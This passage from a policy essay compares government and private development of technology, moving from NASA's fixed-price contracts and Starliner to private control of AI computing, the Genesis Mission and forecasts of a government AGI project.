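If quality improvements were worth twice as much, so that *β*(*i*) = 40√*i*, private ownership would be better even with heavy damage from cost-cutting, yielding $240 million against about $177 million under government ownership. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for developing weapons for roughly this reason. Innovation is very valuable there, and a government can limit the damage by writing performance requirements into the contract.

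The model supports keeping foreign policy inside government, because a government changes its mind so often that a private foreign ministry could demand more money each time. Maintaining a fighter for several decades raises a similar problem, since nobody can predict every repair and upgrade when signing the first contract. The model can therefore support both hiring Lockheed to design the F-35 and buying the data that lets somebody else repair it.

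The model leaves out competition between suppliers, which usually strengthens the case for private ownership, and its main version assumes an honest government. Corruption can lead politicians to privatise too much, while a wish to reward public-sector workers can lead them to privatise too little. The model also assumes that the government can see how good the service is, even if it couldn't prove it in court, so a buyer that cannot judge quality is in a weaker position than the model implies.

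### NASA's change to fixed-price services

During Apollo, NASA paid companies, mostly through cost-plus contracts, to build spacecraft that NASA would own and operate. NASA still buys some equipment this way. In 2019 it hired Bechtel to build a launch tower for its moon rocket under a cost-plus contract worth $383 million. By February 2026, when NASA told the company to stop work, the contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion, according to Keith, in *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*.

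NASA tried a different approach to cargo in 2006, when it began helping companies develop spacecraft to carry supplies to the International Space Station. It paid them fixed amounts for reaching agreed milestones, such as a design review or a test flight, and the companies had to find the rest of the money. They would own the vehicles and could sell flights to other customers. When one of the original firms, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise enough private money, NASA ended its agreement and brought in Orbital Sciences. In December 2008, NASA ordered deliveries from SpaceX and Orbital while both were still developing their spacecraft. SpaceX's Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012.

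NASA gave up much of its power to specify the design, but it could end an agreement with a failing supplier cheaply. Under a cost-plus contract, it would already have paid most of that supplier's costs.

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket partly with this money. In *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), NASA used its standard cost model, which is based on past projects, to estimate the cost of developing the rocket under other arrangements. The estimates were about $4.0 billion with NASA's traditional methods and $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach, compared with the roughly $300 million SpaceX had spent.

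In the model, the commercial approach accounted for only $2.3 billion of the gap between $4.0 billion and $300 million, although people often cite the whole gap as the saving from fixed-price contracting. SpaceX spent $1.4 billion less than the model's commercial estimate, either because the company was unusually efficient or because a model built on older rockets did not fit this one. SpaceX had also already paid to develop an earlier version of the engine for a smaller rocket. The comparison is still strong evidence that NASA's usual methods were expensive, since NASA produced it and had no obvious reason to make those methods look bad.

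### SpaceX, Boeing and the same contract

NASA then used a similar approach for flying astronauts. After the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, it depended on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft and paid up to $90 million a seat, according to its inspector general. In 2014 it gave SpaceX and Boeing fixed-price contracts to develop spacecraft and fly crews to the station. NASA wanted two different designs in case one could not fly.

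NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, which accompanied an audit published in June 2026, allows a direct comparison.

| | SpaceX Crew Dragon | Boeing Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2014 contract | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| NASA certification for carrying crews | 2020 | Not before 2027 |
| Flights with astronauts | 12 missions since certification | One test, in 2024 |

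Both companies missed the original target of 2017, and only SpaceX later caught up. Because the price was fixed, Boeing had to pay most of its extra costs, which had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated that the problems on the 2024 test also cost the government about $200 million.

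Starliner took off on June 5, 2024, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. The crew and flight controllers got four of them working again and docked. NASA brought Starliner back empty that September. The astronauts, who had expected to be away eight to 14 days, returned on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March.

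### What NASA's investigation said about NASA

NASA released its investigation of the flight in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the three root causes the investigation identified. Boeing had not done enough systems engineering, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions they had passed tests for. NASA's "hands-off approach" at the start of the programme had left it without enough data or knowledge to judge the spacecraft. NASA also wanted two working suppliers so much that it accepted more risk.

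Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022. NASA agreed to fly astronauts without resolving the underlying overheating problem. While the crew was at the station, some engineers felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Investigators heard about shouting in meetings and managers who seemed to be lobbying for the spacecraft instead of analysing it.

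Part of the problem was the programme's rules. Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* quotes a passage saying that NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". They also could not require Boeing to address the comments they did make. NASA could refuse the finished spacecraft, but the people who would have to advise on that decision had seen too little of Boeing's design work.

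The inspector general found that NASA also never used its limited contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, so it did not fully analyse the simulator's failures. The agency was overconfident because Boeing had long experience in space and was using parts that had flown before. It accepted unrealistic test schedules. NASA relied largely on Boeing's reputation and was not the "sophisticated buyer" that the Bell Report had called for.

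Isaacman summed up responsibility by saying that Boeing built Starliner but NASA accepted it and launched the crew. He has flown twice on SpaceX's spacecraft, so he may not be a neutral judge of Boeing, its competitor, but the investigators finished their work before he took office.

Zimmerman, a space writer, disagrees with the investigation's emphasis. He blames Boeing, because SpaceX had similar freedom and built a spacecraft that works. He thinks closer supervision would bring back the slow, expensive methods of the past, and that NASA should instead stop buying from companies that do bad work. The comparison with SpaceX does show that a fixed-price contract with light supervision can succeed. But Zimmerman's remedy requires NASA to recognise bad work before it puts people on board, which it did not manage with Starliner.

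Switching suppliers is also hard when there are only two. NASA acknowledged that its wish to keep both had influenced engineering decisions. By June 2026 it had too few flights under contract to crew the station until 2030, and only SpaceX and Boeing could sell it more. The inspector general questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing, partly because NASA had authorised flights that might never happen. In September NASA nevertheless said that it planned to order two more Starliner flights, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). An uncrewed flight was due first, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reported that Boeing had assembled the spacecraft for a launch in January 2027.

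A supplier with a good record can also be hard to overrule. SpaceX, which is developing a lander to take NASA's astronauts to the moon's surface, disagreed with NASA about what manual control the crew should have. In *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin*, Turner (2026) argues from the inspector general's audit of the lander that service contracts let NASA track milestones well but give it limited leverage in technical disputes. When a government buys a service, the owner also runs it day to day, as SpaceX does with its Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine.

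Isaacman has said that NASA relies too much on outside engineers and needs to rebuild its own expertise. NASA could do this without returning to cost-plus contracts. It could keep the fixed price and private ownership while writing stronger inspection rights into the contract and hiring enough engineers to use them. Companies would probably charge more, and reviews would take time. The Starliner flight suggests the extra cost would be worth paying for a spacecraft that carries people.

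### Who should choose what to develop

Fixed-price contracts let SpaceX and Boeing choose their designs, but NASA chose the task. A government can also let firms propose the task. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches using the Air Force's research and development awards to small businesses.

The Air Force traditionally published a list of specific technologies it wanted, and firms competed to develop them. In 2018 it added "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. It ran both kinds at the same time.

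Firms that win awards are probably better than firms that lose, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of the money. The study instead used the scores that Air Force evaluators gave each proposal to compare firms just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it. These firms should have been similar in most other ways, so if the winners then did better, the award was the likely reason.

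Winning an open award made a firm more likely to later raise venture capital and win a military contract outside the small-business programme. The effect on contracts suggests that the armed forces found a use for the firm's technology. Winning a conventional award had no clear positive effect on either outcome, but it did make the firm more likely to win further small-business awards. Some companies may therefore have become good at winning these awards without producing much that anyone else wanted to buy.

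Open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain the results and that openness itself seemed to matter. A firm often knows about a promising technology before any official knows to ask for it. The firm is also more likely to propose something it can sell to other customers, which makes investors more interested.

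The study is good evidence for letting firms suggest ideas when the Air Force does not know what is possible, but weaker evidence about what the armed forces should do when they need something specific. Venture capital funding reflects what investors expect will sell, and they have little interest in a part for an old bomber that only the Air Force flies. A conventional award could supply that part without attracting investors to the firm. The study also looked at firms near the cut-off for small, early awards, so its results may not apply to buying a fighter or a spacecraft.

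The government kept control even in the open competitions, because officials chose which proposals to fund and later decided whether to buy the results. Firms seem better placed to suggest a technology's direction when it has many possible uses and customers besides the government. Officials need to set the direction when the government is the only likely buyer, or when a mistake would harm people who have no say in the contract.

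## 2012 to 2026: frontier AI built with private money

AI has uses in almost every industry, so firms could expect plenty of customers for it without government contracts. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used two Nvidia graphics chips to train a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Google bought their company the next year. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which Sutskever had helped found as a non-profit in 2015. By the time the Pentagon signed large contracts with AI companies in 2025, private investors had already paid for the models it wanted.

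### Who builds the models and owns the computers

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, attributes more than 90% of notable AI models to industry. Deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and the count weights small and huge models equally. But with a share this high, universities and governments can account for only a small fraction of notable models.

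The survey also found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Officials who want to judge these models often lack the information to do so, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, and they usually also lack that principal's formal right to approve the design.

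Companies came to dominate AI computing more recently. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In its data, the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Governments kept building during those years, but more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses the same data, found that performance grew 1.9 times a year for leading public systems and 2.7 times a year for leading industry systems. At those rates, the best public system becomes about seven times as powerful in three years, and the best private one about 20 times.

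The dataset covered an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity as of March 2025, but Epoch AI believed the overall distribution was still broadly representative. Companies announce their machines less often than public laboratories do, so the true private share could be higher, though classified government computers would lower it.

Epoch AI has since retired that dataset. Its newer count instead tracks the AI chips that large companies acquire and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total private share must be higher, because other companies own chips too.

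### Private spending beside federal research spending

Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI, such as on chips and data centres, is close to $1 trillion a year. That is roughly 100 times the $9.4 billion that federal agencies committed to computing research and development in fiscal 2025.

The comparison is rough. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to develop new models, and not all of the trillion dollars is American. The federal figure includes computing research unrelated to AI but leaves out AI projects that agencies classify under other fields. Even if only a tenth of the capital spending supported new models, the ratio would still be about ten to one. The full trillion is about five times what the federal government committed to all research and development that year.

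Quartz, drawing on the AI Index, reported $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, about 30 times the federal computing figure. Adding this to the capital spending would count some money twice, because AI companies use some of what they raise to pay for data centres.

### What the largest companies control

Five companies hold different parts of the supply chain.

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Ways to reach users |
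|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs the most widely used AI chips | Owns far less capacity than the other four | Publishes models that anyone can download | Sells chips and programming tools to most of the industry |
| Google | Designs its own, called TPUs | Owns them and rents capacity to others | Gemini | Search, Android phones and a cloud service |
| Amazon | Designs its own and buys Nvidia's | Owns them and rents capacity to others | Nova | A cloud service that also sells Anthropic's models |
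| Microsoft | Buys mainly from Nvidia, designs some | Owns them and rents capacity to others | Its own, plus rights to use OpenAI's | Windows, Office and a cloud service |
| Meta | Buys mainly from Nvidia, designs some | Owns them mainly for its own use | Llama and its successors | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |

Google comes closest to controlling the whole chain, but it does not manufacture its own chips. Stanford HAI found that almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan.

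OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models but have relied mainly on other companies' data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power since 2019. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, although Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. A developer that relies on these suppliers needs their cooperation to train its next model.

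It is harder to say how much power this gives the suppliers. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity that the company's computing power equals about 1.7 million H100s, and it thought Anthropic had much less at the end of 2025. It also judged that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Data-centre owners therefore have other uses for their chips if one developer leaves. But a developer can rent from several suppliers, and a supplier that has invested in a developer loses money if the developer fails.

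### The public money behind early AI research

Governments nevertheless paid for much of the research that the companies built on. From the 1960s DARPA funded the leading American AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. Developers now use it on language models. Canadian public money supported Hinton's research on neural networks when few companies were interested in it.

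Public laboratories also adopted new hardware early. OLCF, the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge, describes Titan, its 2012 machine, as the first supercomputer to use graphics chips at scale. The Toronto researchers trained their program on two graphics chips the same year.

While the government was the main funder of AI research, it could slow the field. In the mid-1970s DARPA cut support for AI projects that had disappointed it, and research shrank. A similar cut today would hurt universities and reduce the supply of trained researchers, but it would barely affect the budgets of frontier developers.

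The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for giving governments more credit for this kind of early funding in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argued that the state often takes the risk when a technology is too uncertain for private investors, who invest later and collect most of the reward. Her main example was the iPhone, which relied on publicly funded work on the internet, satellite navigation and touchscreens. Its voice assistant, Siri, grew out of a DARPA-funded AI project. She wanted governments to share in the returns, for instance by owning part of the companies that benefit.

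Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi replied in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that funding research is not the same as directing the products that follow. DARPA paid for research on software assistants to help military commanders, for example, but Apple decided to put one in a phone. Companies also usually bear the separate costs and risks of turning an idea into something people will buy.

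Both arguments can be right because they concern different questions. Mazzucato has a strong case that AI companies benefited from public risk-taking, though nobody can know how much private money would have achieved without it. Her case supports a public claim to some of the profits, but it does not show that the government steered the result, since an agency that paid for neural network research in 1990 got no say over a chatbot released in 2022.

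The government could have attached conditions to its grants, but most of this research reached the companies through published papers and newly trained graduates. The rights agencies keep under the Bayh-Dole Act do not cover a model that a company later trains at its own expense using ideas from a paper.

In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator cited Mazzucato's work when it argued for "public AI", meaning computing, data and models that the government owns and runs, along with stricter regulation of private AI companies. It expected government experts to build useful systems and get better at judging what companies offer. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI industry, disagreed in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thought the biggest obstacle was staffing, because the government could not match the pay or working conditions at leading AI companies. He also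 pointed out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already provide national computing facilities through contractors, without owning chip factories or building everything themselves.

Lockwood has a commercial interest, and he says he is not an expert in AI or policy. But the 1962 Bell Report, written by people with the opposite interest, described the same hiring problem. His objection shows that in-house expertise is hard to get, but not that the government can manage without it. He also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold an important product from the government over a policy difference. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over licence limits has since made that doubt harder to justify.

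### What the Genesis Mission does

The Genesis Mission is the federal government's main attempt to use AI in its own scientific work. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, comparing it to the Manhattan Project, and put the Energy Department in charge. Its goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

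The government already owned much of what the Genesis Mission needs. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the main task is to build a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. A researcher could then use one system to plan an experiment, run a simulation and compare the results. Staff from all 17 national laboratories are also assembling a shared library of models and AI agents, and writing tests of whether models are robust, safe and scientifically valid. A department fact sheet describes this work as building on industry's advances.

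In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects for its Genesis Mission. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists who leads them and who takes part.

| Type of organisation | Projects led | Organisations taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
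| Non-profits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies lead 7% of the projects but make up 46% of the participants. Their share of participants is high partly because the department required large teams to include an industry partner, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run.

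### What companies supply to the mission

Companies in the Genesis Mission give the government the use of products they continue to own, whereas in the Manhattan Project the government paid companies to build plants that it would own. By October 2026, Wilkinson reports, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value, because a company can supply its own product for less than it charges.

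Host (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks expected revenue to follow the companies' investment. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch when the free credits run out.

AMD is also helping to pay for Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the company and the department, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). OLCF runs Lux for the department and reserves half its time for the Genesis Mission and the other half for paying users. AMD uses some of the paying users' half for development and testing and can offer some to new partners, so it has a say in who uses a computer at a government laboratory.

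Lux, which has a little over 4,000 AI chips, ranked 14th on a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2026. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, Lux would have less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. The department has other supercomputers, but Tech Policy Press reported that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity.

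Relying on a company's model can cause problems for science even if the company never withdraws it. If a laboratory uses a model through the company's online service, the company can replace the model with a new version, and researchers may then be unable to repeat an earlier result. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives this as one reason for developing an "open-weight" model, whose trained parameters the laboratories can keep. The laboratories could run it on their own computers, preserve one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field.

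A company, Arcee AI, will still do the central engineering on Genesis-Science-1 and leads the work, while laboratory scientists supply reviewed scientific material, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Arcee AI is a much smaller developer than OpenAI or Google. The model will be trained on realistic tasks, such as updating old simulation code or recovering from a failed run, and scientists will judge whether its results are sound. People will have to approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources.

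This gives the government more control than it has over a model it rents. It can help set the training tasks, inspect the parameters and decide when its own laboratories may use the model. But the department plans to publish the parameters, and will then have little practical control over how others use them.

In May 2026, the department also chose Reflection AI, another company that favours open-weight models, to provide models at the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

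### Progress after one year

By November 2026 the department had unveiled the platform, and its consortium of outside partners had grown from about 40 organisations in July to about 70. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). An October round of awards had brought the number of projects to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). That round included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

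These figures measure money and participation, not discoveries. The first teams were chosen only in July, so it is too early to tell whether the mission is making science more productive. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that one of Gil's tests for the mission is whether it produces frontier models tailored to science. Genesis-Science-1 will be an early indication of whether it can.

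Critics worry about the rest of the research budget. The American Institute of Physics reported that critics faulted the administration for proposing to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 7% in fiscal 2026 and for dismissing scientists. Gil rejects reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission. Even if he is right, AI tools will not make up for a shortage of experiments or of people to run them.

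Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for fiscal 2027, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis-related work across three offices to about $468 million. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission's impact. He also wants a law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), since a later president could revoke an executive order. In early December the department was still running on temporary funding that was due to expire on December 11.

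## 2024 and 2025: proposals for a government AI project and forecasts of one

The Genesis Mission gives government scientists AI tools but leaves companies in charge of the most capable models. In 2024 and 2025, several writers proposed or predicted a much larger project in which the US government would control the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work.

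Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

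### Aschenbrenner's project

Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. He thought Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, though they would not have to become government employees. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government.

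Companies would therefore still do most of the work, while officials would have the right to make most of the decisions. Aschenbrenner pointed out that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

He argued that "superintelligence", AI much smarter than any human, would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that it should answer to the same chain of command as the armed forces rather than to a chief executive or a non-profit board. He also thought that no company could keep it from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, including strict vetting of staff and physical protection for data centres. Finally, he argued that companies racing each other would find it hard to stop and fix a safety problem, while a single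 project with a clear lead over China could pause to fix it and still be ahead.

Aschenbrenner presented all this mainly as a forecast. He compared it to March 2020, when Congress ignored covid-19 for weeks and then quickly appropriated more than 10% of gross domestic product. The episode shows how fast the government can spend in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that it would take over research. During the pandemic, officials mostly paid companies to develop vaccines and left them in charge of their own laboratories.

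The military also depends on electricity, steel and jet engines, and none of these led to a Manhattan Project. The government buys them from private suppliers and keeps secret only the last steps in turning them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their supply chain. Aschenbrenner's case for a government project is much stronger if AI resembles nuclear weapons, meaning that a stolen model would be a decisive weapon by itself. AI would be more like electricity if a model became a weapon only when someone combined it with secret data, equipment and plans.

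### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, agreed that the government would seek more control over AI companies but doubted that it would put them all into one project. They defined total nationalisation as the government taking full ownership and control of an industry. In "soft" nationalisation, the government gains influence over companies without owning them, by gradually adding policies as its security concerns grow.

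They described 13 sets of policies, which fall into four groups:

- Management: monitoring a company's daily operations, directing them, or tying its research to national security goals.
- Operations: limiting what a company may develop, who may buy it, how customers may use it, and how much computing power goes into it.
- Security: setting rules for staff, research secrets, cybersecurity and the containment of deployed models.
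- Finance: buying shares in a company, or regulating and taxing its profits in a special way.

The first three groups cover all five decision rights, so a government could in principle steer a company closely without owning any of it or paying for its research.

Cheng and Katzke argued that total nationalisation would be a last resort, partly because American policymakers have favoured private competition since the 1980s. Buying the companies was also hardly feasible, since Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and Nvidia about $3 trillion. The government could instead seize just their AI laboratories, but the companies had built their long-term plans around AI, and shareholders would fight the seizure in court and in Congress.

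This is a good argument against buying the companies, but Aschenbrenner's project did not require that. He said it need not look like "literal nationalization". The more important disagreement is whether the government would merge the companies' research or regulate each company separately.

A commenter on the essay objected that its reasons treat AI as a normal technology. If officials became very worried about superintelligence, they would find ways round the legal and financial obstacles. The reply was that owning a company is different from controlling it. A government might want a lot of control over cyberattacks and weapons development but very little over commercial uses. Officials would also probably need several years to become so alarmed, and would try weaker measures first. That answers the objection for the near future, but it leaves open what the government would do if the weaker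 measures failed. The question reached a wider public in early 2026, when the Pentagon confronted Anthropic over military uses of AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

### A count of 27.5 inventions

One way to check these predictions is to look at past inventions. Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher, compiled a list of important technologies from the 1880s to 2023. The list included technologies with many uses across the economy, ambitious scientific goals, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. An exploratory analysis of 27.5 of these innovations (the list counts some only in part) estimated how often the US government was in control. Control meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology.

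By that definition the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5, or 28%. The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for expensive projects and 24% for cheaper ones, but only eight projects were expensive, and the government controlled three of them. The analysis found no clear decline over time.

Contractors completed only 22% of the inventions under government control, and government employees apparently completed the other 78%. This seems to contradict the claim that governments outsource their technology.

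This result depends on who counts as a government employee. The analysis counted people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, whatever their other affiliations, because they were working mainly for the government. Yet most of them worked for companies and universities under contract. The analysis classed the University of Pennsylvania team that built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, as academics, although they also worked under a military contract.

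The table shows the result if the Manhattan Project's staff count as contractors too. It also shows the result if the bomb counts as half a case, since credit for some inventions is divided in the data. For instance, only a third of the digital computer is attributed to US government control.

| Treatment of the Manhattan Project | Finished by government staff | Finished by contractors | Contractors' share |
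|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees, as in the original | 6.04 | 1.67 | 22% |
| Contractors, counted as half a case | 5.54 | 2.17 | 28% |
| Contractors, counted as one full case | 5.04 | 2.67 | 35% |

If the bomb counts as one full case, changing its category raises the contractors' share by 13 percentage points. Because one invention can change the result this much, the sample cannot show how often contractors do the government's work. The analysis was also based only on who brought an invention to its final form, so it could miss years of research by contractors before a government team finished the invention.

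The 22% also leaves out every invention the government did not control. Government employees finished only about six of the 27.5 inventions under the original classification, and about five if the bomb counts as contractors' work. The full list therefore gives little support to the idea that governments usually build important technologies with their own staff.

Another problem is that the list's classifications depend on when an invention is considered to have happened. The list treats the aeroplane as private because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, although military orders shaped much of the later industry. It also records no US government control over the decoding of the human genome, even though the government started and funded a large public project to do it. Under the rule used for the Wright brothers, control of AI would be classified by the affiliations of the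 scientists who designed the first neural networks decades ago, which tells us little about a future AGI project.

### The 2025 forecasting workshop

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, made a larger attempt to use this kind of evidence. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy.

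The participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system to make AI research ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States developed such a system by the end of 2035. In principle, researchers could test for this speedup by giving some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the new system, and having judges compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

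A project counted as government-led only if the government did both of the following:

1. It decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. It acquired the finished model, so that it could decide whether and how to use its copy.

This definition excludes a government that can halt a company's training run but never gets the model. It also excludes one that has no say during training but can demand a copy afterwards. Because the definition depends on decision rights, a government with both powers could qualify even if a private company did all the technical work.

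Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the participants data on 35 past US innovations, arranged in five classes. Some innovations belong to more than one class.

| Class | Government-led | Why advanced AI might be similar |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | 63% | It is difficult to build, with an uncertain payoff |
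| Technologies with beneficial and harmful uses | 57% | It would have many of both |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US gross domestic product | 78% | It may need vast amounts of money |
| Past AI developments | 23% | Earlier AI may be a guide to later AI |

The range is wide because the forecasts depend heavily on what advanced AI is compared to. Someone who compares it to past megaprojects would expect the government to lead it, while someone who compares it to earlier AI models would expect a company to.

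### Why the data tool gave 59% and the participants 34%

The workshop also provided an interactive tool that combined the five classes. With every class weighted 1, the tool gave a 59% probability of a government-led project, while the plain average of the five shares is 52%. The figures differ because the tool used linear regression to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then calculated that chance for a technology with all five.

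Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government leads 50% of ordinary inventions, that being a megaproject adds 25 percentage points, and that being an AI system subtracts 15. The government would then lead 75% of megaprojects that do not involve AI and 35% of AI systems that are not megaprojects. The average of those is 55%, but the regression would predict 60% for an AI megaproject (50 + 25 − 15).

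The tool's 90% interval ran from 21% to 88%, so the difference between 52% and 59% is not important. Giving all five classes the same weight assumes that the history of AI is no more informative about future AI than the history of megaprojects is.

The participants' average estimate was much lower, at 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The participants also gave a range for what a perfectly informed forecaster might estimate, which on average ran from 11% to 61%.

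Eight of the 11 raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but most only slightly. Their first estimates predicted their final ones very well. They had reasons to think AI would differ from the historical cases. Four expected the government to support companies and let them keep the lead, because of its pro-market principles or its lack of expertise. Four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. But three thought competition with China could push the government to act.

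The workshop is a useful, careful record of what some informed people believed, but 11 people are too few for much statistical precision. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledged that there is little evidence that this method works for forecasting events many years away. For comparison, the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a "government project" developing transformative AI at 13%, though its question was somewhat different.

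The 34% also leaves out some ways the government could come to control advanced AI. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, which the definition excludes. Some expected officials to ignore a system that merely sped up research and to step in only when a later one did something more alarming.

### Who would do the work in a government-led project

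Participants divided the 34% among five possible forms of government-led project.

| Form | Probability | Reasons participants gave for and against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium: the government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | It avoids picking one winner, but rival companies may work together badly |
| Contractor: one company agrees to do the work | 9% | The company would get money and perhaps legal protection, but the government may not want to choose one |
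| Government laboratory: one does the whole project | 4% | The government could hire researchers from companies, but its laboratories are far behind in computing and especially talent |
| Nationalisation: a company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it, but employees might resign |
| Legal compulsion: the government forces a company to do the work | 3% | A rival country's breakthrough could prompt it, but companies are already trying to build such a system |

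A private company would do the work in the contractor and compulsion scenarios, and companies would probably do much of it in a consortium. These three scenarios account for 26 of the 34 percentage points. In the scenario that accounts for the other eight, a government laboratory would finish the work, but its staff might not be government employees, because the workshop's definition includes contractor-operated laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore.

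Anderson-Samways and Delaney described the Manhattan Project as a precedent for a consortium. The analysis of 27.5 inventions had counted the same project as the work of government employees. Both labels are consistent with who was in charge, but only the consortium label reflects how many companies and universities did the work.

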